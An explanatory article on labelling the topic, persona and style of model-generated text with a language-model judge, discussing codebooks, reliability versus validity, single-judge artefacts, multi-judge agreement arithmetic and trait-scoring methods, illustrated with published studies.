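# Labelling the topic, persona and style of generated text with a language-model judge, and checking that the labels are reliable

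## What labelling generated text with a language model involves

Labelling generated text with a language model is a research method for describing what language models write. Researchers collect texts from one or more models, ask another language model to name a property of each text, and count the answers. The property might be the text's topic, the persona it expresses (a teacher, a salesman, a confidant) or its style. Researchers use this method mainly because a model can produce hundreds of thousands of texts, and most teams don't have enough people to read them.

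The *generator* is the language model that wrote the text, and the *judge* is the language model that labels it. The judge includes the model's prompt and settings, because the same model can return different labels with a different prompt. An *attribute* is the property that a label records.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used the method to study what models write when given no subject. They collected 256,000 texts from sixteen models in four families and had one judge label the topic of each. More than half of what OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote was programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%). Meta's Llama models tended towards literature. The DeepSeek models wrote about religion more often than the others, in 4.6% of their texts, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, the next highest. The accuracy of these percentages depends on how accurately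 the judge labelled the texts.

### Describing and grading

The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" usually refers to grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a model either pick the better of two answers to the same question or score a single answer. Descriptive labels don't measure quality, so a dull sermon and a brilliant one would both have religion as their topic. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had the same ten models describe sentences by rating their sentiment and toxicity, and grade answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect. Rating toxicity is close to grading, though, because few people use the word neutrally.

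A label can be wrong even if it doesn't judge the text's quality. "This text is about religion" is a claim about the text, and whether it is true depends on what the label means. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, sorted tweets by whether they were relevant to content moderation, the screening of users' posts by social media companies. Under their instructions, a tweet that Twitter has flagged as "disputed" counts as irrelevant, because it is an example of moderated content but does not discuss moderation. A labeller that marks it relevant has therefore made a mistake.

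Other texts have no single right label. A Python script that solves a mathematical problem could be labelled programming or mathematics. When Kwon and Zou compared several judges, the two most common disagreements were computer science versus mathematics and medicine versus biology.

### From texts to a conclusion

Labelling starts with collecting texts, and how they are collected affects the results. Kwon and Zou gave the generating models 36 short openings that named no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They left out the chat formatting that normally marks who is speaking, because with it the models often just asked the user what to discuss. They also cut each text off where it started repeating itself.

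The next component is the *codebook*, the written definitions and rules that determine which label a text should receive. Some are long, such as the one Gilardi and colleagues wrote for their research assistants, which defines content moderation in detail and gives rulings on awkward cases. Kwon and Zou used two short instructions, one asking for "a broad class of discipline" and the other for a more precise topic within it, each with a string of examples. Their judge wrote its own labels, an approach called an *open vocabulary*. In a *closed vocabulary*, the judge has to choose from a fixed list.

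The researchers then put the codebook and one text into a prompt and send it to the judge. They usually want the answer in a form a program can read. Kwon and Zou asked for JSON, a plain-text layout of named fields, as did Vaugrante and Hagendorff. Kwon and Zou's judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the sixteen generators. They recognised that this overlap could cause bias and later tested for it.

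A program parses the output by extracting the label and tidying it up, which involves some decisions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted "True" and "true" as the same answer. Kwon and Zou merged "sport" with "sports" by hand when they compared judges. They also dropped 9,682 texts, 3.8% of the total, for which the judge had returned "unknown" or "failed". Dropping texts does little harm to a comparison if the losses are spread evenly across generators. But if one generator writes more muddled prose that the judge can't label, the remaining texts no longer represent that generator.

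Researchers then calculate the *prevalence* of each label, the share of a generator's texts that have it, and compare generators. They report the result in a sentence like "DeepSeek often generates religious content". The sentence doesn't mention the judge, which is part of why it is so easy to trust the method too much.

Studies vary in how much they check the labels behind such a sentence. Kwon and Zou looked briefly over about 200 labels early on and thought them reliable enough, but didn't measure their accuracy. They had also labelled about 100 texts by hand and found human labelling costly and not reliable enough across such a range of topics. Later they had two other judges relabel 32,768 of the texts, and the main differences between families held. Many studies check less. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2026 analysis by Yang and colleagues, which found that fewer than 8% of language-generation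 studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

### The forms a label takes

Content analysts had sorted out the possible forms of a label before language models came along. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, list judgments of kind, of magnitude and of frequency. Model judges mostly return labels of these sorts:

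- One category out of several. Gilardi and colleagues had six topics for their tweets.
- Several categories at once, so that the Python script can be both programming and mathematics. A judge can also fill in separate fields for, say, topic and tone, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) calls multi-field annotation.
- Yes or no: is this tweet about content moderation?
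- A graded score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had toxicity ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, among others. Kwon and Zou had a second judge, Claude-4.5-Opus, place 31,732 mathematical and programming texts on four levels from basic to expert.

The form of the labels matters when counting errors. A label on a seven-point scale can be slightly wrong, such as a 5 in place of a 6, but a yes-or-no label can't. A codebook that forces one category onto a mixed text will produce disagreements between labellers who both understood the text.

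### Consistent and wrong

*Reliability* is how consistently the same texts get the same labels when the same labeller or a different one labels them again. *Validity* is how well the labels capture the attribute that the researchers wanted to measure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* repeats the standard view that validity requires reliability. Labels can, however, be reliable without being valid.

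Suppose a judge assigns the label "religion" to every text that contains the word "God", and to no other. It is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same labels on every run, but it wrongly labels an office worker's "Oh God, the deadline" as religion and misses an introduction to Buddhist meditation. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe the same trade-off for keyword rules in general, which anyone can replicate but which tend not to capture the concept they are meant to measure.

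Real judges can also be consistent but inaccurate, though the failure is less obvious. Gilardi and colleagues ran ChatGPT twice over the same texts at a low randomness setting. The two runs gave the same label 97% of the time on average, whereas pairs of trained human coders matched 79% of the time. They called the figure "intercoder agreement", though both runs used the same model. On one yes-or-no task, judging the relevance of tweets from January 2023, ChatGPT's labels matched those of the trained coders only 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. ChatGPT repeatedly misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users, and the prompt gave no example of such tweets.

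Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a wider gap, this time in quality scores. A small judge, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 97.3% of 300 answers exactly the same score on all three runs, yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, where 1 would be a perfect match. The raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings does not explain the low correlation. The model is old and weak, so nobody should expect those numbers from a current judge, but even a strong judge can be consistent without agreeing with human raters.

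Researchers can test a judge by comparing its labels with *reference labels*, which they treat as correct and which people usually assign. This comparison gives much better evidence than the judge's agreement with itself, but an agreement score does not show whether an error comes from the codebook or from the model that applies it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore treats the two as one system. The reference labels may also be inconsistent.

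Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that a model can reach the same label as a person by relying on a surface feature that only tends to accompany the attribute. People can also rely on such features. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates for signs of attraction. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Pita's interpretation is that both the model and the people mistook negative wording for rejection.

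### When the finding belongs to the judge

A judge's shortcut misleads researchers most when they compare generators. In an invented example, generators A and B write 1,000 texts each, and a careful reader would find the persona of a teacher in 100 texts from each. The judge, however, labels a text "teaching" if and only if it contains a numbered list. A uses numbered lists in 400 texts and B in 50, so the labels show A as a teacher eight times as often as B, although a careful reader would find no difference.

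This is a *single-judge artefact*, a finding that comes from one judge's habits rather than from the attribute in the texts. The generators in the example differ in their layout. Running the judge again or collecting more texts will not remove the artefact, and more texts will only make the wrong figure more precise. Hayes and Krippendorff raised the same concern about human coders in 2007, asking whether data reflect the idiosyncrasies of the people who made them or properties on which others could also agree.

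Layout, such as a numbered list, can sway a language-model judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The judges were 2023 models comparing answer quality, so these figures are weak evidence of how often layout sways judges now.

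Pita takes a closer parallel for descriptive labels from Ashwin and colleagues, who had four models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen labels, the errors correlated with characteristics of the people interviewed, sometimes strongly enough to reverse the apparent difference between groups. The best of the four models did poorly overall, but a model they trained on the same labels showed this problem for only one of the nineteen, so the difficulty of the material was not the cause.

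### Where the method comes from

The codebook, the independent labellers and the concern with reliability all come from content analysis, the systematic study of texts and other communications. In the late nineteenth century this meant measuring how many newspaper columns went to a subject. By the middle of the twentieth, social scientists were training people, called coders, to apply written categories, and were checking whether two coders working separately reached the same result. Word lists and statistical classifiers later automated part of the work. According to Nakamura and colleagues, researchers saw these tools as imperfect approximations of human reading and attributed any disagreement with human labels to the machine.

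Large language models changed the procedure because researchers could now give them the same written instructions as human coders. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) tried this with GPT-3, and shortly afterwards Gilardi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the codebooks they had written for their research assistants. Across 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than paid crowd workers and cost less than a third of a cent per label. A few months later, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements of chat answers agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Labelling generated text combines the codebooks of the earlier studies with Zheng and colleagues' use of one model to read another's output.

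The models have improved a good deal since. Nakamura and colleagues had thirteen of them label texts from fourteen political science studies and found that the recent ones agreed with attentive human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The models disagreed among themselves mostly on texts that also divided the human coders. This weakens the case for treating the human label as right by default. Model labels still need checking, though, because every task in the study was a yes-or-no one, the three coders were the authors themselves, and the texts were political science material, so a generator's formatting habits could not have misled the coders or the models.

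A checker has to answer three questions. The first is whether the judge gives the same labels when it labels the same texts again. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, calls this stability and ranks it as the weakest evidence. The second is whether the judge agrees with people more than chance would predict. If the people's labels can be trusted as a standard, this tests accuracy, which Krippendorff ranks highest, though he warns that such standards are rarely available. The third is whether the judge agrees with other judges that apply the same codebook. Krippendorff calls agreement between independent coders replicability and ranks it between stability and accuracy. The judge with the bias towards numbered lists would pass the first test every time. Comparison with careful human readers would reveal the bias, and so would comparison with a second judge that did not share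 it.

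## Topic labels and how they are assigned

A topic label names what a text is about. Topic differs from genre, which is the form a text takes. A recipe and a history of bread belong to different genres, but both are about food. Topic also differs from the task a user sets, since a request to translate the recipe is still about food. A topic is not the same as a keyword either, since a proof that there are infinitely many primes is about mathematics even if the word "mathematics" never appears in it. Kwon and Zou first tried software that extracts key phrases from each text, but gave it up because it worked badly on proofs and program code.

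Published topic labels often mix up topic and genre. Kwon and Zou report that the Qwen models often write multiple-choice exam questions, which their judge treated as a subcategory of education. But multiple-choice questions are a genre. A multiple-choice question about cell division is about biology, and a judge that puts it under education lowers Qwen's measured share of biology.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own users, mixes topics with tasks. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of the sampled conversations. The paper calls these topics, but "writing" is a task. The GitHub user cipherself reposted the prompt behind these figures in *openai-classifier-prompts* (2025). The prompt is for labelling the "capability" the user wants, and its examples of "argument or summary generation" include a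 request to summarise the Book of Matthew, which Kwon and Zou's judge would probably have labelled religion.

Other schemes label the topic separately from what the user is trying to do. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) records a function for each conversation (what the user asks for) and a topic (what the request is about), with nine broad categories of each. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) labels the user's action at every turn and the topic once per dialogue.

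### Fixed lists and free wording

Studies that use the same closed vocabulary, or fixed list, can compare their results directly. But a text on a subject missing from the list must still get one of the listed labels. OpenAI's list has 24 entries, and none of them is religion. One of the prompt's examples for "cooking and recipes" is "Is turkey bacon halal?", which is as much a question about religious law as about food. A study using this list could not have found that DeepSeek writes about religion more than other models do.

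Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, compared this list with a method that uses no preset list. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and labelled them with OpenAI's categories. They also used software to group similar conversations within each country. Religion emerged as a theme in Nigeria and Pakistan, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. OpenAI's 24-entry list has no entry for religion. It does have one for health, fitness and self-care, so health, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also count among the hidden subjects, disappears only when researchers combine the entries into broad groups such as "practical guidance".

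Grouping can also miss a subject, because a cluster forms only if there are enough similar conversations. Religion did not emerge as a theme in Brazil, yet Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a Brazilian user who pasted in a verse of scripture and wrote about preparing for a religious role.

Most closed lists include at least one category for texts that can't be assigned a listed topic. OpenAI's list has "other" for clear requests that fit no entry and "unclear" for messages whose purpose is hard to make out. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, has a single "Other/Unknown" category among its seven. Separate categories are more useful, because many "other" labels suggest that the list lacks a topic, while many "unclear" labels suggest that the texts are too short or muddled to label. Kwon and Zou's topic prompt offered neither option, but their judge still labelled some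 texts "unknown". A judge that guessed more often would have assigned topics to some of these texts, leaving fewer to exclude.

A judge with an open vocabulary can label a text "religion" even if that topic is not on a list, but it may also call one subject by several names. Kwon and Zou's judge produced 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, which covered 98.6% of the data, as well as some rarer ones. Agreement between judges was about 3% lower when variants such as "social science" and "social sciences" were not merged by hand. Plurals are easy to merge, but labels such as "algorithm design" and "algorithmic problem solving" are harder, and both appear in their results as separate subcategories of programming.

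Free wording can also exaggerate differences between generators. Within programming, the GPT-OSS models wrote mostly about those two subcategories, while DeepSeek's most common one was Fortran. A Fortran program that finds the shortest route through a network could get any of the three labels. Kwon and Zou interpret the many zeros in their subcategory comparison as specialisation, but some may only reflect which aspect of a text the judge named.

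The examples in a prompt probably also influence how judges word their labels. Kwon and Zou's prompt gives twelve example categories, including mathematics, programming and biology but not computer science, medicine or religion. The two most common disagreements between judges are computer science versus mathematics and medicine versus biology, and in each pair only the second label is among the examples. Perhaps some judges follow the examples more closely than others.

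Clustering can do the merging automatically. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for instance as a request for a social media caption.
2. A program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for summaries with similar meanings.
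3. An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings that lie close together.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title, and then the system sorts the groups into broader ones.

Summaries that mention "sport" and "sports" should end up in the same group without anyone having to notice the two spellings. The drawback is that no one sets the boundaries between groups. In one test, Clio put many questions about geopolitics into a group for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Tamkin and colleagues call this technically correct, but the group covers more than one subject.

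### Two levels, and texts with two topics

Many schemes have a broad label and a narrow one. Kwon and Zou's judge wrote both, such as mathematics and topology, in the same answer. OpenAI's judge chose only the narrow label, and the researchers then assigned each narrow label to a broad group, so the same narrow label always had the same broad one. Kwon and Zou's prompt didn't specify which broad label each narrow label belonged to, so their judge could put number theory under mathematics in one text and under programming in the next.

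Model families that share a broad topic can differ at the narrow level. In Kwon and Zou's data, mathematics was among the five most common categories for every family. Within mathematics, GPT-OSS wrote mostly number theory, while the other families wrote mostly algebra, often basic arithmetic or simple polynomials.

Even with two levels of labels, Python code that solves a mathematics problem could be labelled as either programming or mathematics. Kwon and Zou's prompt requires the judge to choose the one category that best captures the text as a whole. OpenAI's prompt breaks ties by choosing the capability most relevant to the last message. This makes the choice more predictable, but it can mean that most of a conversation is ignored. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the OpenAI study, describes a test of the companion prompt, which separates work from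 other uses. The judge labelled an invented conversation as not work, although it was about work until a casual final message.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) avoids this by labelling each message and giving the conversation its most frequent label. This method suits a conversation that changes subject halfway, but a script that is about programming and mathematics at the same time needs two labels. *Dataset Signatures* allows several labels per conversation, so the shares of the nine functions add up to 227% in one of its sets of conversations.

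If each text gets only one label, a rise in the share of programming has to lower the share of another topic, even if the generator writes as much mathematics as before. If texts can have several labels, each share can change independently. Researchers with only single labels can still combine the categories that judges tend to confuse. Kwon and Zou report a combined share for mathematics and programming, which stays the same whichever of the two labels a judge picks for the Python script.

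### The sixteen-model comparison

Kwon and Zou's study shows how much these choices matter for a comparison of generators. Each model wrote 16,000 texts. Among those that the judge could label, the shares by family were:

| Family | Models | Mathematics and programming | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama | 5 | lowest of the four | 1.9% |

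Llama's most frequent category was literature, at 9.1%, and it also wrote a good deal of psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%).

Kwon and Zou had Claude-4.5-Opus and Gemini-2.5-Flash relabel a random sample of 32,768 texts to test whether using GPT-OSS-120B as both judge and generator had biased the labels. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude chose the same category for 74.97% of the texts, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini for 71.72%, and Claude and Gemini for 71.54%. All three agreed on 63.29%.

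These four figures are enough to work out how often a majority label exists. The 74.97% on which GPT-OSS-120B and Claude agree includes the 63.29% on which all three do. Subtracting one from the other leaves 11.68% on which only Gemini differs, and the other pairs work the same way:

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | reported directly | 63.29% |
| Only Gemini differs | 74.97 − 63.29 | 11.68% |
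| Only Claude differs | 71.72 − 63.29 | 8.43% |
| Only GPT-OSS-120B differs | 71.54 − 63.29 | 8.25% |
| All three differ | the remainder | 8.35% |

Exactly two judges agree on 28.36% of the texts, so a majority label exists for 91.65%. This calculation assumes that if the first label matches the second and the second matches the third, then the first also matches the third. Identical words always meet this condition, but synonyms merged by hand meet it only if each word belongs to one fixed group. If someone matched "sociology" with both "social science" and "anthropology", but did not match those two with each other, a text with these three labels would fall into two rows of the table, and 91.65% would be slightly too high.

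Kwon and Zou suggest that majority voting could reduce bias, but they kept GPT-OSS-120B's labels for the full dataset. In the sample, the other two judges would have outvoted it on 8.25% of texts, no more often than either of them would have been outvoted. But these rates are averages over all the model families, and GPT-OSS models wrote only an eighth of the texts, so the judge could have labelled its own family's writing unusually without changing the averages much. A majority can also be wrong, since different judges may make the same mistakes.

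The result for mathematics and programming is consistent across the three judges. All of them put the combined share above 50% for GPT-OSS and lowest for Llama. In the original labels, GPT-OSS is 29 percentage points ahead of Qwen, the family with the next-highest share.

The relabelling provides much less support for the claim that DeepSeek writes about religion more than Qwen does. With about 32,000 DeepSeek texts and 112,000 Qwen texts, the two-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the disagreement between judges. About 4,100 of the relabelled texts would have come from DeepSeek, and two points of that is about 80 texts. If the judges disagreed about DeepSeek's texts as often as they did overall, any two of them gave different labels to more than 1,000 of those texts. The overall agreement rate is little help in judging how reliably they label religion,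 because religion is too rare to affect it much.

Borderline texts could produce the whole gap between the two families. In an invented example, 2.4% of each family's texts are plainly religious, and another 2.2% of DeepSeek's texts and 0.2% of Qwen's discuss ethics and quote some scripture. A judge that labels these borderline texts religion gets Kwon and Zou's figures, 4.6% and 2.6%, while a judge that labels them philosophy gets 2.4% for both families. The two judges would still agree on 97.8% of DeepSeek's texts and 99.8% of Qwen's.

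Some evidence beyond the judge's labels suggests that DeepSeek often writes about religion. The sample that Kwon and Zou print is clearly religious and cites Matthew, John and Hebrews. Their maps of the texts, made with two different embedding models, both show DeepSeek texts concentrated in a region that the judge labelled as religion. The judge did not affect the positions on the maps. A proper test would compare the share of each family's texts that each judge labels as religion, and check how often the other judges agree when one chooses that label. Kwon and Zou's discussion of the relabelling does not mention religion. DeepSeek probably writes about religion more than Qwen does, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference from GPT-OSS is more certain, because the judge would have had to miss nearly all of GPT-OSS's religious texts to produce it by mistake.

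The results for difficulty are weaker than those for topic. Claude-4.5-Opus rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 56.4% for DeepSeek, 35.7% for Qwen and 27.6% for Llama. When Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the texts again, GPT-OSS still had the largest share at these levels, but the gaps between model families were smaller.

Some of the gap may come from the codebook. The prompt puts all competition-style problems in the "expert" level, so a text can receive that label because of its format. Kwon and Zou also describe the mathematics levels as running roughly from elementary school to college, but the judge's prompt sets them about one stage higher, with "advanced" meaning undergraduate work and "expert" meaning graduate or olympiad level.

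Kwon and Zou did not measure their labels' error rate against human labels, so the best evidence for the labels is that three models often agree. If all three mislabel a type of text in the same way, the study would not reveal the error.

### Topic labels checked against people

Some studies of chatbot conversations compare their topic labels with human ones. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) had two people label 100 requests for advice without seeing the model's answers. With seven topics, the two people agreed on 76% of the requests, and the model agreed with each of them on 67%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72 between the two people and about 0.61 between the model and each person. With 25 topics, the people still agreed on 73%, but the model's agreement with them fell to 58% and 60%.

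*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* concludes that the model performs within the range of human disagreement. This overstates the model's performance, which is below the human figure for both categories and subcategories. The model's figure is also seven to nine points lower for subcategories than for categories, while the human figure is only three points lower. Each point represents one of 100 requests, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a judge's subcategories are probably less accurate than its categories.

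Thoughtful Technologist reports that human annotators using OpenAI's topic list agreed with one another only to a kappa of 0.46 on 149 conversations. Labels with so little agreement are a poor standard for testing a judge. The disagreement is probably due partly to the list itself, which puts similar requests under different topics. In the prompt's examples, a request to explain derivatives and integrals counts as tutoring, while a request for the integral of sin(x) counts as mathematical calculation.

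Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the same list. They checked two of their other classifiers by hand, but not the topic labels. Instead, they compared the overall share of each topic with the shares OpenAI had published, and found them close. This is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because they used OpenAI's prompt and one of its models, so they would have reproduced many of its errors.

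The way researchers choose texts for a human check can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* reports 82% agreement between its judge and a human on twelve kinds of health request, with a kappa of 0.78. But all 100 messages in the check had the same label as the conversation they came from. This excluded messages where the conversation had moved on to something else, which are probably harder to label.

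When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio, manual reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The researchers also had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in fifteen languages, each on a subject from one of twenty known categories. Clio grouped the conversations by itself and then matched its groups to the twenty categories, and 94% of the conversations ended up in the right one. On a similar set about harmful subjects, with eighteen categories, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material.

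The 94% probably overstates how well Clio would do on real conversations, because Claude wrote each artificial conversation to fit a single category. The main failure in the manual review of real conversations was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for. If any of the requests were harmful, the summary tended to focus on those and was more likely to omit the harmless topics.

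## Persona and style labels and how they are assigned

A text's persona is the character it seems to come from, such as a patient teacher or a pushy salesman. Its style is how it is written, which may be formal or chatty, terse or flowery, in paragraphs or bullet points. Neither depends on the topic. The same bread recipe could come from a bored chef or an excited one, and either could write it in long or short sentences.

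Researchers have not agreed on a definition of persona. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that the field uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". They treat a persona as a tendency in a model's behaviour, defined by a short description and a scoring guide, so in practice what counts as the persona depends on how these are written. They define "evil" as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people out of malice, and "impolite" as rude or brusque behaviour that skips social niceties. Under these definitions, wording alone can make a text impolite, but whether it is evil depends on what the character wants.

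Lists of traits often mix persona and style. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) scored two models on 53 traits, which include persona traits such as "conscientiousness" and "evil" as well as "loquacious" and "hyperbolic", which describe wording.

### Where persona and style come apart

An invented message reads, "You know I only want what's best for you, so don't bother your sister with this. Just send me the card number and I'll sort it out." The wording is warm, but the writer is isolating the reader and asking for a card number. A judge that can give only one label has to choose between "caring" and "manipulative", and a judge that relies on wording will choose "caring". A codebook with separate fields for tone and aim lets the judge record both.

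Several traits that Zeng and colleagues used for models answering as clinicians have the same problem. Empathy, premature reassurance and excessive validation can all sound kind. A psychologist who had not seen the results rated empathy as desirable and premature reassurance as undesirable. The difference is whether the patient's situation justifies the comfort, so a judge needs to see the patient's message as well as the reply.

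To label other traits, a judge needs to know facts from outside the conversation. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) scored texts for "hallucination", the tendency to invent facts to seem knowledgeable. A judge can label such a text correctly only if it can recognise which facts are invented.

A text can also describe cruelty without being cruel, as a history of a massacre does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had this problem because they studied base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Base models continue a passage instead of answering a question, so the researchers often had them continue a sentence about a man called Alex. One continuation describes Alex as a psychopath with no conscience who tortures people for fun. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1-mini, gave it 94.8 out of 100 for evil. The judge gave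 81.6 to another continuation, from a story prompt without Alex, that reads like notes on a novel and includes the line "it is unclear whether he is evil or not".

A crime writer could have written either passage. The scores are reasonable if the label describes a character in the story, but misleading as evidence that the narrator is malicious. A persona codebook therefore has to state whether the label applies to the narrator or to someone the narrator describes.

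The judge can also attach a trait to the wrong person. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define "sycophantic" as telling people what they want to hear. In one of their prompts, someone asks Alex to assess an overly optimistic plan. In the continuation, somebody tells Alex that he has the greatest potential for achievement, so he receives the flattery instead of giving it. The judge still scored the text 77.1 for sycophancy. The text came from a model very early in training and is barely coherent, so any reader would find it hard to label, but a judge that responds to the mere presence of flattery would give the same score.

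### The trait requested and the trait perceived

Researchers often produce test texts by instructing a generator to show a trait. Using the instruction as the reference label can be wrong, because the generator may not comply. For example, a generator asked for a cruel answer may not write one.

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) prompted a generator to write texts showing traits from 402 scales, each running between opposites such as joyful and miserable. On 54 of the scales, one end was morally worse than the other. When the prompt only named the trait, the generator produced too few clear examples of the worse end on 18 of these scales. When the prompt also named a fictional character known for the trait, the generator produced enough on all 54. Both prompts asked for the same trait, so the request alone would not have reliably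 indicated what the texts contained.

A generator can also convey a trait that nobody requested. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play one side of 1,080 conversations in English and 1,080 in Japanese. They varied the personality trait, the role (salesperson, customer or someone chatting) and the expressive style (emotional, rational or unspecified) in its instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how strongly GPT-5.2's lines expressed each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

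Even with no trait in the prompt, the judge rated the English-speaking salespeople and customers as more conscientious and less open than the people chatting. Across conversations with and without an instruction to be open, role explained about 42% of the variation in perceived openness, and the instruction explained about 25%. For neuroticism, the instruction explained about 93%. Expressive style had a large effect on perceived conscientiousness and agreeableness, so a study that labels persona may partly be measuring style.

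Whether that counts as an error depends on the study's claim. If the claim is about how texts come across, a salesperson's lines that seem conscientious should be labelled conscientious, whatever trait the prompt specified. If the claim is that one generator has a more conscientious character than another, the researchers need to give both the same role and style.

Nagao and colleagues describe their scores as estimates of perceived personality, and warn that they have not shown that people would perceive the same traits. They did have a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rate the English conversations. The correlation between the two judges' scores ranged from 0.90 for neuroticism to 0.50 for agreeableness. Even for agreeableness, their average ratings for each combination of instructions typically differed by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, among the smallest gaps for any trait. The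 correlation was probably low because almost all the conversations were agreeable, which left little variation for the judges to rank.

A persona label also describes only the text the judge reads. Geng and colleagues estimated the personality expressed in 256 fictional characters' quoted lines and compared it with personality ratings by people who knew the stories. They made the estimates from a model's internal activity, without a judge. For 7% of the characters, the two profiles pointed in opposite directions. For example, Little John's blunt lines in the Robin Hood stories seemed cold, but people rated him as a warm companion.

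### Scoring a trait from 0 to 100

A persona label can be a category, such as "teacher", but studies of character traits often use a graded score. A widely copied method comes from *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). Izawa and colleagues, who use the same method, describe how it works:

1. The researchers put a description of the trait into a prompt, together with the question and the generator's response.
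2. The prompt asks the judge for a single number from 0 (the trait is absent) to 100 (strongly present), or the word "REFUSAL" if the generator refused to answer.
3. A program looks up the 20 tokens, or units of text, that the judge was most likely to produce as its answer, and how likely each one was.
4. The program keeps the tokens that are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and discards the rest.
5. It averages those numbers, giving each one a weight that reflects its probability.

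As a formula, the score is Σ n·p(n) ÷ Σ p(n), where n is each number kept and p(n) is its probability. Suppose a judge has the following candidate answers for one text:

| Candidate answer | Probability | Number × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.40 | 32.00 |
| 70 | 0.25 | 17.50 |
| 75 | 0.15 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| REFUSAL | 0.05 | discarded |
| Other words | 0.05 | discarded |

The products add up to 62.75 and the remaining probabilities to 0.90, so the score is 62.75 ÷ 0.90, or 69.7. The judge's most likely answer was 80. Geng and colleagues keep a response as a clear example of a trait only if it scores above 70 or below 30, so they would keep this one at 80 but discard it at 69.7.

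Because the weighted average uses more of the judge's output than a single printed number, it can separate two texts that would both have received an 80, and it does not depend on which number the judge prints on one run. It requires access to the judge's token probabilities, and each number from 0 to 100 must be a single token, as Izawa and colleagues note is the case for OpenAI's models. If a model splits 85 into an 8 and a 5, the probabilities for the first token do not give the probability of 85.

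Averaging also hides how the judge's probability is spread across the candidate scores. A judge that splits its probability equally between 0 and 100 produces a score of 50, and so does a judge that puts all its probability on 50. On the scale of opposites that Geng and colleagues use, 50 marks a text that shows neither trait clearly. Researchers who save the probabilities as well as the average can at least distinguish a judge split between the extremes from one that gives the middle score a high probability.

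Very different texts can get similar middling scores, as two examples from Izawa and colleagues show. One response advises a person who has missed a deadline to mention unexpected problems, and adds that it isn't really their fault. It scored 53.8 for "loser", a defeatist persona that blames failure on outside forces, which seems fair for a mild form of the trait. Another response, meant to be a funny answer about recycling, breaks down into the word "like" repeated over and over. It scored 55.9 for humour. The judge scores coherence separately, and gave the first text 89.5 and the second 0.3. Without the coherence score, the second text would look mildly funny.

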